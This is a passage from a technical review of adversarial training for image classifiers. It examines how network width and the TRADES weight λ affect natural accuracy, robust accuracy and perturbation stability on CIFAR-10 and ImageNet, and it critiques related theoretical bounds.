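Under TRADES, correctly classified images are slightly more stable at width 10 than at width 1. S still falls because the wider network makes fewer mistakes, and misclassified images are more stable than correctly classified ones. Out of 10,000 test images, the narrow network misclassifies 2,374, of which 2,152 keep their wrong label under perturbation. The wide network misclassifies 1,510, of which 1,307 keep theirs. The number of stable errors therefore falls by 845, while the number of images that are both correct and stable rises by 637, from 4,781 to 5,418. The net loss of 208 stable images accounts for the whole fall in S.

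One can separate the effect of the shrinking group from changes within the groups. Suppose that the wide network had its own natural accuracy but the narrow network's conditional stability, 62.7% among correct images and 90.6% among wrong ones. Its S would be

0.849 × 62.7% + 0.151 × 90.6% ≈ 66.9%.

This is 2.4 points below the narrow network's value and also below the measured 67.25%. Greater stability among correctly classified images adds back about 1.0 point, and lower stability among misclassified images takes away 0.6. At λ = 6, then, higher accuracy alone would have lowered S by more than it actually fell. It is misleading to call the wide network more vulnerable on this evidence, because more of its correctly classified images withstand the attack, both in number and as a proportion.

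The comparison is imperfect because the two networks classify different sets of images correctly. The wide network's set probably includes harder images that the narrow one gets wrong, which would tend to lower its R/A. Measuring both networks on the images they both classify correctly would fix this, but it requires results for individual images. The differences are also small. At λ = 6, R/A differs by 1.1 points between widths 1 and 10, while A at width 10 varied between runs by ±0.8 points. However, R/A is higher at width 10 than at width 1 for all six values of λ, by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

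The original claim is better supported between widths 5 and 10, where R/A falls by 0.7 to 1.2 points at every λ and A rises only slightly. Under TRADES, stability among correctly classified images therefore rises and then partly falls back as the network widens, whereas S only falls.

The runs with the loss difference support Wu and colleagues more directly. At λ = 1, R/A falls from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. S drops by 4.9 points, about 3.0 from the change within the correct group and about 1.6 from the smaller number of errors. R/A also falls between these widths at the other four values of λ. Whether width lowers stability in this sense seems to depend on the penalty.

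The row for width 10 and λ = 2 may contain an error. Its published averages imply that only 68% of misclassified images are stable, compared with 78% to 83% in the other rows. R also rises by 2.1 points from the previous row, while A and S barely change. The result that λ = 2 is best for width 10 depends on this row.

Splitting S in the same way makes the effect of λ look more substantial than that of width. Under TRADES at width 10, S rises by 4.8 points between λ = 6 and λ = 18. About 4.0 of these points come from greater stability among correctly classified images, as R/A rises from 63.8% to 68.6%. Only 0.6 come from the larger number of errors, so S works here as Wu and colleagues intended.

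Other experiments on size mostly report accuracies without S. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the width and depth of networks of the same family under ordinary adversarial training, kept the most robust version from each run and tested it with stronger attacks. Larger networks had higher R and higher A. Shape also affected R, with a network of 46 layers and width 15 scoring 0.96 points higher than one of 28 layers and width 20 at about the same training time. These results are evidence against a general rule that width reduces robust accuracy at a fixed λ. They don't show how S changed, because A and R only narrow S to a range, which is 15 points wide for the baseline with 28 layers and width 10 (A = 84.85%, R = 50.80%).

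Widening a network also uses computation that could go into training on more images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a network with 82 layers and width 8 reached R = 71.59% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. It beat the previous best network, which had 70 layers and width 16, by about one point with the same training compute and less than a third of the parameters. The two networks also differ in depth and training data, so the comparison helps show how to allocate compute but gives little evidence about the effect of width alone.

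Without adversarial training, a different measure of stability rises with width. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) defined "class stability" as the average distance from an input to the nearest label change. They trained convolutional networks and fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They then enlarged the perturbation step by step until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with width and levelled off. This is compatible with the fall in S because an average distance can grow while the share of images beyond a fixed ε shrinks, and because these networks had no robust regularisation term. Like S, class stability ignores whether the label is correct, and the fully connected networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

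### Stability during training

S also changes within a run. Wu and colleagues tracked it under TRADES at widths 1, 3, 5 and 10, and it gradually declined while A and R rose for most of the run. Their explanation is that training has to break the perfect stability of the untrained network. If errors are more stable than correct predictions throughout training, the falling number of errors must also lower S. A fall in S is therefore not a warning sign while accuracy is still rising.

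Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even as the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training. In their rerun of TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They saw the same decline on three other image datasets, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it.

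When natural accuracy holds steady, Wu and colleagues' view that falling stability causes the decline in robust accuracy follows almost directly from the definitions. For example, if A stayed at 85% in the TRADES rerun, the stable share of correct images must have dropped from about 66% to 58%. Unlike the fall in S with width, this would be a loss of stability among images the network classifies correctly.

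Training TRADES to the end instead of stopping at the best point lowered R by 6.5 points, nearly three times the gain Wu and colleagues got from raising λ from 6 to 18 at width 10. Networks with different λ are therefore comparable only if training stopped at equally good points. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the learning rate quickly after the 75th pass, which they describe as an early-stopping version of the original schedule. Their plots of S during training use the original schedule, so the late decline in those plots does not apply to the grid.

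They also argue that overfitting does not explain the effect of width, because the penalty is already larger for wide networks during training. At λ = 6, a network of width 10 had a lower ordinary loss than one of width 1 but a higher penalty. This rules out an effect that appears only on test images, but it does not show that labels change more often in wide networks, since the penalty also depends on how confident the network is.

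Later work examines when robust overfitting occurs and what reduces it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ε = 2, 4, 6 and 8 brightness levels and finds that the decline is more severe for larger perturbations and relatively mild at 2. Gowal and colleagues averaged a network's parameters over successive training steps, which raised R by 1.41 points and kept it near its peak for about 25 passes, so the exact stopping point mattered less. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reviews the problem and still describes early stopping and averaging as partial remedies. It lists sharp loss landscapes and memorisation of non-robust training examples as suspected causes.

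### Checks with weight perturbation and on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs. They used width 10 and three values of λ.

| λ | A | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.82% | 59.01% | 73.95% |
| 12 | 81.20% | 59.34% | 76.65% |
| 18 | 78.43% | 58.72% | 77.54% |

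S again rises throughout, while R peaks in the middle. Wu and colleagues present the peak as further support for a larger λ, but this evidence is weak because doubling λ from 6 to 12 raises R by only 0.33 points and lowers A by 3.62, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs. Comparing methods at λ = 6 is more informative. Weight perturbation has nearly the same natural accuracy as plain TRADES (84.82% against 84.90%), but its S is 6.7 points higher and its R is 4.8 points higher. Its R/A is also higher, at 69.6% against 63.8%, so this gain does not come from additional errors. S therefore does not depend on λ alone, and two networks with the same λ can differ in S by more than the whole range of the grid at width 10.

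The check on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, compares widths 1 and 2 of a 50-layer network at λ = 1, using a faster form of adversarial training. S fell from 72.29% to 70.10%, while R rose from 38.34% to 51.65%. Natural accuracy rose from 53.24% to 66.67%, but these are top-5 figures, which count an image as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest scores. A, R and S are defined by the single highest score, so dividing R by these figures does not give the share of correct images that are stable. If the reported R also uses the single highest score, S − R still gives the stable errors, which fell from 34.0% to 18.5% of all images. The decline in S would then again result from two larger changes, a 13.3-point rise in correct and stable images and a 15.5-point fall in stable errors, and would not mean that the wider network is worse.

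### Width Adjusted Regularization

Testing six values of λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues propose Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which tunes λ by hand on a thin network and then transfers the ratio of ordinary loss to penalty, rather than λ itself, to the wide one. They assume that the best ratio stays roughly the same as the width changes.

The method first finds the best λ for the thin network and records the ratio ζ = (ordinary loss) / (penalty) at the end of training. The wide network then starts with λ = 0 and updates it as training proceeds:

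λ_new = max( λ_old + α · (ζ − ordinary loss / penalty), 0 ), with α = 0.1.

If the penalty is too large relative to the ordinary loss, the current ratio is below ζ and λ rises. For example, with ζ = 30 and a ratio of 28, one update adds 0.2 to λ. If the ratio is above ζ, λ falls, but never below zero. After each update, the network takes an ordinary gradient step with the new λ.

Wu and colleagues tuned a network of width 0.5 in 18 GPU hours and obtained λ = 6 and ζ = 30. They compared WAR with two alternatives: keeping λ = 6, and trying all six values from the grid.

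| Width | Method | λ | R | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep λ = 6 | 6 | 47.81% | 30 |
| 1 | Try six values | 9 | 48.01% | 72 |
| 1 | WAR | 9.12 | 48.06% | 30 |
| 5 | Keep λ = 6 | 6 | 54.45% | 38 |
| 5 | Try six values | 12 | 55.61% | 120 |
| 5 | WAR | 14.37 | 55.62% | 38 |
| 10 | Keep λ = 6 | 6 | 54.18% | 50 |
| 10 | Try six values | 18 | 56.43% | 192 |
| 10 | WAR | 16.43 | 56.46% | 50 |

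WAR matches the exhaustive search at every width, and at width 10 it takes about a quarter of the time. Its advantages in R over the search are all 0.05 points or less, which is too small to be meaningful. The final λ increases with width, in line with the grid. The algorithm uses only the two losses, not S.

A simpler rule, using λ = 12 for every network, would have done nearly as well here. It gives R = 47.87%, 55.61% and 55.98%, at most 0.45 points below each network's best value in the grid. This could not have been known before running the grid, but it shows that missing the best λ lowers R only slightly once λ is well above 6.

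Two details could make WAR hard to reproduce. The printed algorithm penalises the loss difference, while the comparison concerns TRADES, which penalises the KL divergence. A ratio of 30 is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' loss plots for widths 1 and 10, where the ordinary loss runs from about 0.25 to 2.25 and the penalty from about 0.1 to 0.4. The algorithm may scale the two terms differently.

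### Choices of λ in later work

No one appears to have repeated the grid of widths and regularisation strengths while reporting S. Many researchers keep λ fixed at 6, as in *SORA* and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

Studies that do vary the weight have mostly tested smaller values. *MemLoss* (2025) varies the λ of TRADES between 1.5 and 4 and finds the usual trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, compares 1, 3 and 6. It finds similar results for 3 and 6 and concludes that 6 is optimal, but it does not test whether a higher value would be better. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does use a 34-layer network of width 10, and varies a regularisation weight from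 1 to 5 in a modified form of TRADES. Robust accuracy hardly changed under PGD, while under AutoAttack it rose and then fell slightly at 5. That weight may not correspond to the λ of plain TRADES, so the result does not contradict a best value of 18.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of architectures and training choices, sets λ to 1 on the grounds that tuning it would give TRADES an advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which has no weight to tune. But Wu and colleagues' general objective gives ordinary adversarial training a weight, and raising it from 1 to 1.75 at width 10 increased R from 50.12% to 53.65%. Setting λ = 1 for both methods doesn't make the comparison neutral either, because λ multiplies a different penalty in each. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, R for TRADES was 6 points lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 5. A fairer comparison would tune both weights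 with the same budget and report A, R and S for each setting.

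## Theories of network width and stability

Wu and colleagues found in their experiments that wider networks had lower perturbation stability (S). They proposed a theoretical reason, which is that the slope of a network's loss can grow with its width. Later theoretical work concludes that width eventually makes networks more stable, or that stability requires a large network. Part of this conflict comes from different uses of the word "stability", but the theory of Wu and colleagues also does not explain their own measurements.

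### Lazy training

Much of the theory concerns very wide networks in a regime called lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes a lazy model as one that behaves like its linear approximation around those values. Width makes this possible because the output is a sum over many units. If each of 10,000 units shifts its contribution by 0.0001 in a useful direction, the output changes by 1, although no unit has changed much. The paper also shows that, even without great width, almost any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero and has a suitable scale.

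Lazy training makes proofs easier because the weights stay close to their starting values, which are random numbers with known statistics. One can therefore calculate properties of the trained network from the starting weights and bound the small error that training adds. This approach is called neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory.

### The gradient bound of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues consider a fully connected network with H layers of m units each. Its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. They fix the first and last layers and keep every other weight matrix within a distance R/√m of its starting value. Their Lemma 4.2 then applies to wide networks and small perturbations in Euclidean distance. With high probability, the gradient of the loss at every x' in the perturbation set satisfies

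‖∇L(x', y)‖ ≤ C · √(mH),

where C is a constant. Making the network four times as wide therefore doubles the bound.

The proof starts from the chain rule. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the product of all the weight matrices, with inactive units set to zero. The derivative of the loss is at most a constant by assumption. At the starting weights, the matrix product is at most of order √(mH). Training and the perturbation can change it by at most an amount of order

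(R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m).

The lemma requires R/√m + ε to be no larger than c/(H⁶ (log m)³) for a small constant c. At this limit, the change is of order √(m / log m), which is smaller than √(mH). The growth with width therefore comes from the random starting weights, and training adds only a smaller correction.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the local Lipschitz constant scales as the square root of width, and that this explains why wider networks are more vulnerable. However, their lemma gives only an upper bound, which can grow with width even if the constant does not. For example, a network that gives every input the same output satisfies the lemma at any width, but its local Lipschitz constant is always zero.

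*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) contains a calculation that allows a less trivial check. In a network with one output, weights of variance 2/m up to the last hidden layer, and output weights of variance 1, the expected squared change in the linearised output at the start of training equals the squared length of any fixed small shift of the input. Summing over the d input dimensions gives a typical initial gradient norm of √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this is about 55 at every width, even though the bound keeps rising with m.

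The lemma also leaves out the regularisation strength λ. It holds for any weights close enough to their starting values, however they were trained, so it cannot explain why a larger λ raises S or why a wide network should need a larger λ. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves that adversarial training can bring sufficiently wide networks to a low robust training loss. The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks near their starting weights can approximate a step function. If the worst-case loss is low on nearly every training image, nearly all of those images keep their labels under perturbation. A very wide network can therefore be highly stable on its training data while its weights stay close to their starting values.

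Even a proof that the gradient grows would not settle the matter, because a steeper network can also have larger margins.

The conditions of the lemma are also far from those of any experiment. For a network of 34 layers (H = 34), H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so ε would have to be below one billionth, whereas the perturbation set that Wu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 reaches a Euclidean distance of 1.74 at its corners. Zhu and colleagues note that the lemma also requires m/(log m)⁶ to be at least H¹². Ignoring constants, this means more than 10¹⁸ units per layer for the same network.

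The better evidence comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues, who trained WideResNets of several widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and estimated the local Lipschitz constant of the loss throughout training. At each iteration, they summed the absolute values of the loss's derivatives at each of the ten attack steps and kept the largest sum. Wider networks generally had larger values, which shows that their loss is steeper under real adversarial training. These values are lower bounds on the constant, since ten points can miss the steepest place in the perturbation set, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the constant grows as the square root of width. Despite the steeper loss, correctly classified images were not less stable overall in the wider networks. R/A, the share of those images that are stable, was slightly higher at width 10 than at width 1 in the TRADES runs.

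### Zhu and colleagues: average change in output

Zhu and colleagues also call their measure "perturbation stability", but it is a different quantity, and larger values are worse. They draw x' at random from a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x and calculate the average of

‖∇f(x)ᵀ (x − x')‖,

where f(x) is the list of output scores. In the lazy case they average over inputs, perturbations and random starting weights. The formula approximates how far the scores move, whether or not the label changes, so unlike S it depends on the scale of the scores.

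Random perturbations are also much milder than adversarial ones. In d dimensions, the gradient's component along a typical random direction is only about 1/√d of its length, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Zhu and colleagues prefer an average because a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case. That is a fair reason to define another measure, but it means their results are not about resistance to attack.

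Their main theorem covers lazy training without adversarial examples. For a network with o outputs and He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the average output change per unit of ε is at most of order

√(H³m/d) · e^(−m/H³) + √(o/d).

The term with the exponential is meant to account for the change in the gradient during training, and √(o/d) comes from the starting weights. When m is small, increasing it raises √m faster than it lowers the exponential, so the bound gets worse. Beyond m = H³/2, the exponential falls faster than √m rises, and the bound falls towards √(o/d). For a four-layer network on handwritten digits, with all constants set to 1, the bound is 1.00 at width 16, 1.09 at width 32, 0.55 at width 128 and 0.12 at width 512.

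The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. With He initialisation, the bound grows polynomially with depth. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of every weight and multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(H−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness in this case, but note that such deep networks are hard to train because the signal shrinks from layer to layer.

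At the start of training, though, this benefit is only a matter of scale. Multiplying every weight in a LeCun network by √2 turns it into a He network. Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, this makes all the scores of a ten-layer network 32 times larger without changing any predicted label. The two networks therefore have the same S, although their average output changes differ by a factor of 32.

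Zhu and colleagues compare their theorem with Wu and colleagues' theorem and an earlier one from *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Huang and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights by multiplying one factor per layer, (√h₁ + √h₂) · σ, where h₁ and h₂ are the widths on either side of the layer and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. The table gives the three bounds under NTK initialisation, where the weights have variance 2/m up to the last hidden layer and 1/o in the output layer.

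| | Upper bound on output change per unit of ε | As m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | H² · m^(1/3) · √(log m) + √(mH) | Grows as √m |
| Huang and colleagues | 2^((3H−5)/2) · √m | Grows as √m |
| Zhu and colleagues | √(H³m/o) · e^(−m/H³) + 1 | Rises, then falls towards 1 |

These bounds are consistent, because a quantity that stays constant as the width grows satisfies all three. In the bound of Huang and colleagues, each hidden layer between two others of width m contributes 2√m · √(2/m) = 2√2, whatever the width. The factor √m comes entirely from the output layer, whose weights do not shrink as m grows. The bound's growth with width therefore depends on the initialisation.

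If the bound of Zhu and colleagues were sound, it would be the most informative of the three, but its proof has a gap. The proof bounds the probability that training changes the gradient by more than δ by

exp( −(uδ² + m²) / (H³(m + 1)) ),

where u does not depend on δ. The steps leading to this formula work only when uδ² is at least m, yet the proof then integrates over every δ from zero upwards. At δ = 0 the formula would mean that training almost certainly leaves the gradient of a very wide network exactly as it was. The networks in the theorem have no bias terms, so their output equals the gradient multiplied by the input. An unchanged gradient would mean that the network had learned nothing. Including the missing range of δ adds a term of order √(m/o) under NTK initialisation, which grows with width as fast as the other two bounds. The conclusion that width eventually stops hurting may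 still be true, but this argument does not prove it.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 50 epochs, with 11 widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. At every depth, the average output change first rose with width and then fell. Convolutional networks showed much larger differences between depths, and in ResNets the rise and fall were slight. The formula does not predict where the peak lies. For two layers, it gives a peak at width 4, below the narrowest network tested, yet the measured curve still rose at first. Differences in the size of the scores could also account for part of the pattern.

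Another theorem covers two-layer networks outside lazy training that start from very small weights and are trained only briefly. Its bound on output change falls steadily with width. The bound is ε times a sum over the hidden units of the size of each unit's incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight. For inputs of length 1, the same sum is an upper limit on the network's score, so the scores must also tend to zero as width grows. The theorem therefore describes a network that has not yet learned its targets. It also requires a width well above the square of the number of training examples, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. In the experiments, two-layer networks initialised this way did have smaller output changes than lazy ones, and the changes shrank with width, which supports the claim better than the theorem does.

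### The law of robustness

A separate line of theory asks how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting n noisy examples in d dimensions with p parameters requires a Lipschitz constant K of at least about

√(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A smooth fit, with K near 1, therefore needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

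The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of the inputs under which any smooth function stays close to its average value almost everywhere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states that a function with Lipschitz constant K departs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cK²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. A smooth function therefore takes at least one of the values 0 and 1 with probability below about exp(−d/K²), so its chance of fitting n random labels is around exp(−nd/K²). A family with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the law. The general law assumes weights of limited size, whereas *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the two-layer case without that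 limit.

A classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. von Berg and colleagues therefore replace smoothness with class stability, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest label change. They consider a finite family of classifiers and write p for the logarithm of its size, which is comparable to the number of parameters. If p is at least n and a classifier fits its training labels better than any member of the family can predict new ones, then, apart from constants, its class stability is at most

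√(cp/(nd)),

or a floor of order √(c/d) if that is larger. With about as many parameters as examples, both limits shrink as 1/√d. Raising the limit to a level that does not shrink with dimension again takes about nd parameters. If the data lie near a surface of lower dimension, that dimension can replace d, and the requirement may be much smaller.

For infinite families, such as networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues need a stronger measure, because a small change in the weights could otherwise flip many labels. They divide the average margin by the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which accounts for both margin and slope, whereas the lemma of Wu and colleagues covers only slope. With two classes, this ratio never exceeds class stability, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it.

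The law sets a ceiling on stability but does not guarantee that a large network will reach it. It also applies only to classifiers that fit noise in their labels. An adversarially trained network whose training is stopped early may not fit its training labels that closely, so the law may not apply to it.

When von Berg and colleagues trained networks without adversarial training, class stability rose with width on CIFAR-10, both in fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and in convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024. It generally rose on MNIST too, even in networks whose units output only one of two values. The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd.

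To estimate the distances, they ran several attacks, including PGD, at seven radii from 0.01 to 2.0. For each test image they recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the label, or 2.0 if every attack failed. Recording 2.0 lowers the average when an image's true distance is greater, but missing a closer label change raises it, so they are only partly right to call the averages conservative lower bounds. Failures were most common for the largest networks, so capping distances at 2.0 probably understates the benefit of width.

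The rise had two exceptions. In eight-layer networks trained on MNIST, stability first fell as width increased. Training stopped at 99% accuracy on the training images, which took the narrow networks up to seven passes through the data and the widest only two. Training can keep enlarging the margins after the labels are correct, so the extra passes would favour the narrow networks. When von Berg and colleagues gave every network seven passes, stability rose across the whole range of widths. In networks they trained on artificial Gaussian data with a large variance, and so a large c, stability fell at the greatest widths even though all the networks trained for equally long.

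### Where extra width helps or hurts

Huang and colleagues returned to adversarial training and asked which part of a network should be wide. They used WideResNet-34, whose layers form three consecutive stages, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the worst-case loss. They first varied the depth of each stage independently, which gave 125 networks. The most robust had 22 million parameters and R = 54.03%. Its first two stages were deeper than usual, but its last stage had only one block of layers instead of five. The standard network had 46 million parameters and R = 51.43%, and ranked 45th.

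They then narrowed one stage at a time. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, at least until the width factor reached 4. Narrowing the last stage raised robust accuracy, except at the final step. The last column of the table is calculated from their published accuracies.

| Width factors by stage | Parameters (millions) | A | R | Stable among correct (R/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
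| 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 | 87.13% | 52.04% | 59.7% |
| 10, 10, 8 | 33.8 | 87.17% | 52.62% | 60.4% |
| 10, 10, 6 | 24.1 | 86.80% | 53.57% | 61.7% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 | 87.03% | 54.28% | 62.4% |
| 10, 10, 2 | 12.7 | 86.79% | 53.95% | 62.2% |

This comparison avoids the main problem with the width experiments of Wu and colleagues, where the networks differed greatly in accuracy. Here A varies by less than 0.4 points, so the gain in R must come from greater stability among correctly classified images. Huang and colleagues also found that S rose as they narrowed the last stage. Small differences in R may not be reliable, though, because the network with factors 10, 10 and 4 has R = 54.28% in this comparison and 54.99% in another table of the same paper.

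In that other table, the widths of all three stages grow together in the ratio 10 : 10 : 4. From a quarter of this size to one and a half times it, A rises from 80.61% to 87.68% and R from 50.90% to 55.33%, but R/A is 63.1% at both sizes. Huang and colleagues found better stability in the smallest network, whose accuracy was much lower. Since R/A is the same, the smallest network's higher S must come from stable errors.

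They also estimated Lipschitz constants, this time from the scores instead of the loss, by dividing the change in the scores under attack by the size of the perturbation. The estimate fell as they narrowed the last stage. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the estimate for the whole network, but it improved neither S nor robust accuracy. This is direct evidence against treating a lower Lipschitz constant as a substitute for higher stability.

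### What accounts for the disagreement

Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues disagree partly because they define stability differently. Wu and colleagues count the labels that stay the same under the worst perturbation, while Zhu and colleagues measure the average change in scores under a random one. As width grows, both the average change and the number of stable labels can fall, so neither result refutes the other. Class stability is closer to S, since both depend only on where labels change, but the two can move in opposite directions.

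Training accounts for another part. Von Berg and colleagues trained without a robustness penalty, whereas in Wu and colleagues' experiments the balance between ordinary loss and penalty may shift with width at the same λ. Such comparisons are sensitive, since a difference of five passes was enough to reverse the effect of width in the eight-layer MNIST networks.

It is still unclear whether greater width alone makes correctly classified images less stable under adversarial training at a fixed λ. Wu and colleagues found that the effect depended on the penalty, and Huang and colleagues found that it depended on which stage of the network was wider. None of the theories includes λ, and the lazy-training results require networks too wide to build. A useful experiment would train the same architectures at several widths for the same length of time, with and without the penalty, and measure margins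 and slopes as well as label changes.

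## Comparisons among training methods and published models

Wu and colleagues varied only the regularisation strength λ and the network's width in their grid. Published models differ in many other ways, and for most of them only natural accuracy (A) and robust accuracy (R) are available. Perturbation stability (S) must then lie between R and R + (1 − A). These bounds are sometimes enough to tell which of two models is more stable, but often they are not.

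### Nine published models

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues attacked nine published CIFAR-10 models with PGD and plotted A, S and R for each, but did not print the values. They comment on three of the methods. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and class weights so that only the angles between them matter, mainly raised S. Pretraining, which starts adversarial training from a network already trained on other images, mainly raised A and slightly lowered S. Robust self-training, which uses one network to label 500,000 unlabelled images and then trains another on these and the originally labelled images, raised both A and S.

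RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, lists A and R for all three methods. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Method | Layers, width | Extra data | A | R | Range of S | R/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34, 10 | No | 84.9% | 53.1% | 53.1–68.2% | 62.5% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 34, 20 | No | 85.1% | 53.7% | 53.7–68.6% | 63.1% |
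| Pretraining | 28, 10 | Yes | 87.1% | 54.9% | 54.9–67.8% | 63.0% |
| Robust self-training | 28, 10 | Yes | 89.7% | 59.5% | 59.5–69.8% | 66.4% |

The ranges of S overlap too much to confirm or refute what Wu and colleagues saw in their plot. But R/A, the share of correctly classified images that are stable, is practically the same for hypersphere embedding and pretraining. If pretraining has the lower S, it is probably because it has fewer stable errors, like the wider TRADES networks in the grid. Robust self-training has a more substantial advantage, since it has both the highest A and the highest R/A.

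These results are weak evidence about the effect of λ, because the four models also differ in depth, width and training data. Hypersphere embedding also changes how the network computes its scores, so the same λ would not have the same effect in it. Another table by Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how large these other influences are. In a network with 34 layers and width 10, replacing plain TRADES with their method for adjusting λ raised R under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 54.73%. With the unlabelled images added, their method reached 60.02%, a further gain about three times as large, even though that network had only 28 layers. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra images, because Wu and colleagues found that a different learning-rate schedule worked best with them.

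The closest to a controlled comparison is between robust self-training and their method, using the same architecture and unlabelled images. The R values differ by only 0.49 points (59.53% against 60.02%). Measuring the effect of λ properly would require retraining each method at several values of λ with the data, architecture and training time held fixed.

### Accuracy and stability when classes are far apart

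The trade-off that Wu and colleagues see between A and S could come from the images themselves or from the way people train networks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, addressed this by measuring how far apart the classes are. (This is a different group from Yang, Kong and Kim, who proposed the weighted penalties described earlier.)

They call a dataset r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label under the maximum norm. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, both about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance between training images was 0.094 after they removed three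 duplicate or very noisy images.

Separation of this kind allows a classifier with A, R and S all equal to 100%. Yang and colleagues construct one by giving each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choosing the class with the lowest score. Take an input x of class y. Its own score is 0, and every other score is at least 2. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each score by less than 1. The score for y therefore stays below 1 while all the others stay above 1, and the label cannot change. The strip example used earlier to illustrate TRADES lacks this property, because its strips touch.

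The theorem shows only what is possible. Nobody could train the classifier it describes, because that classifier needs the distance to the complete set of images in each class, including images that nobody has collected. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. The measured separation does not guarantee that this would be accurate, because a test image that is 0.22 away from every training image of the wrong class may be even further from those of its own class. Still, the result rules out one possible explanation for the trade-off, which is that perturbations of the usual size are large enough to turn an image of one class into a recorded image of another on these datasets.

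### How the training methods compared

Yang and colleagues then trained networks with several methods and measured A, R under a ten-step PGD attack, and an "empirical Lipschitz constant". To calculate this constant, they searched for the perturbation of each test image that maximises the change in the outputs divided by the size of the perturbation, and averaged these maxima. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 and adds the range of S.

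| Method | A | R | Range of S | Empirical Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0–6.2% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 21.3–40.6% | 28.5 |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 22.1–30.6% | 94.7 |
| Robust self-training, labelled images only | 83.9% | 41.8% | 41.8–57.9% | 23.8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 43.5–60.0% | 26.2 |
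| TRADES, λ = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 43.7–58.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 48.6–64.1% | 13.1 |
| TRADES, λ = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 52.3–67.6% | 8.1 |

Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at the original image, and local linearity regularisation penalises deviations of the loss from a linear approximation around that image. Robust self-training has a lower R than ordinary adversarial training in this comparison, which suggests that its good results among the published models came mostly from the unlabelled images.

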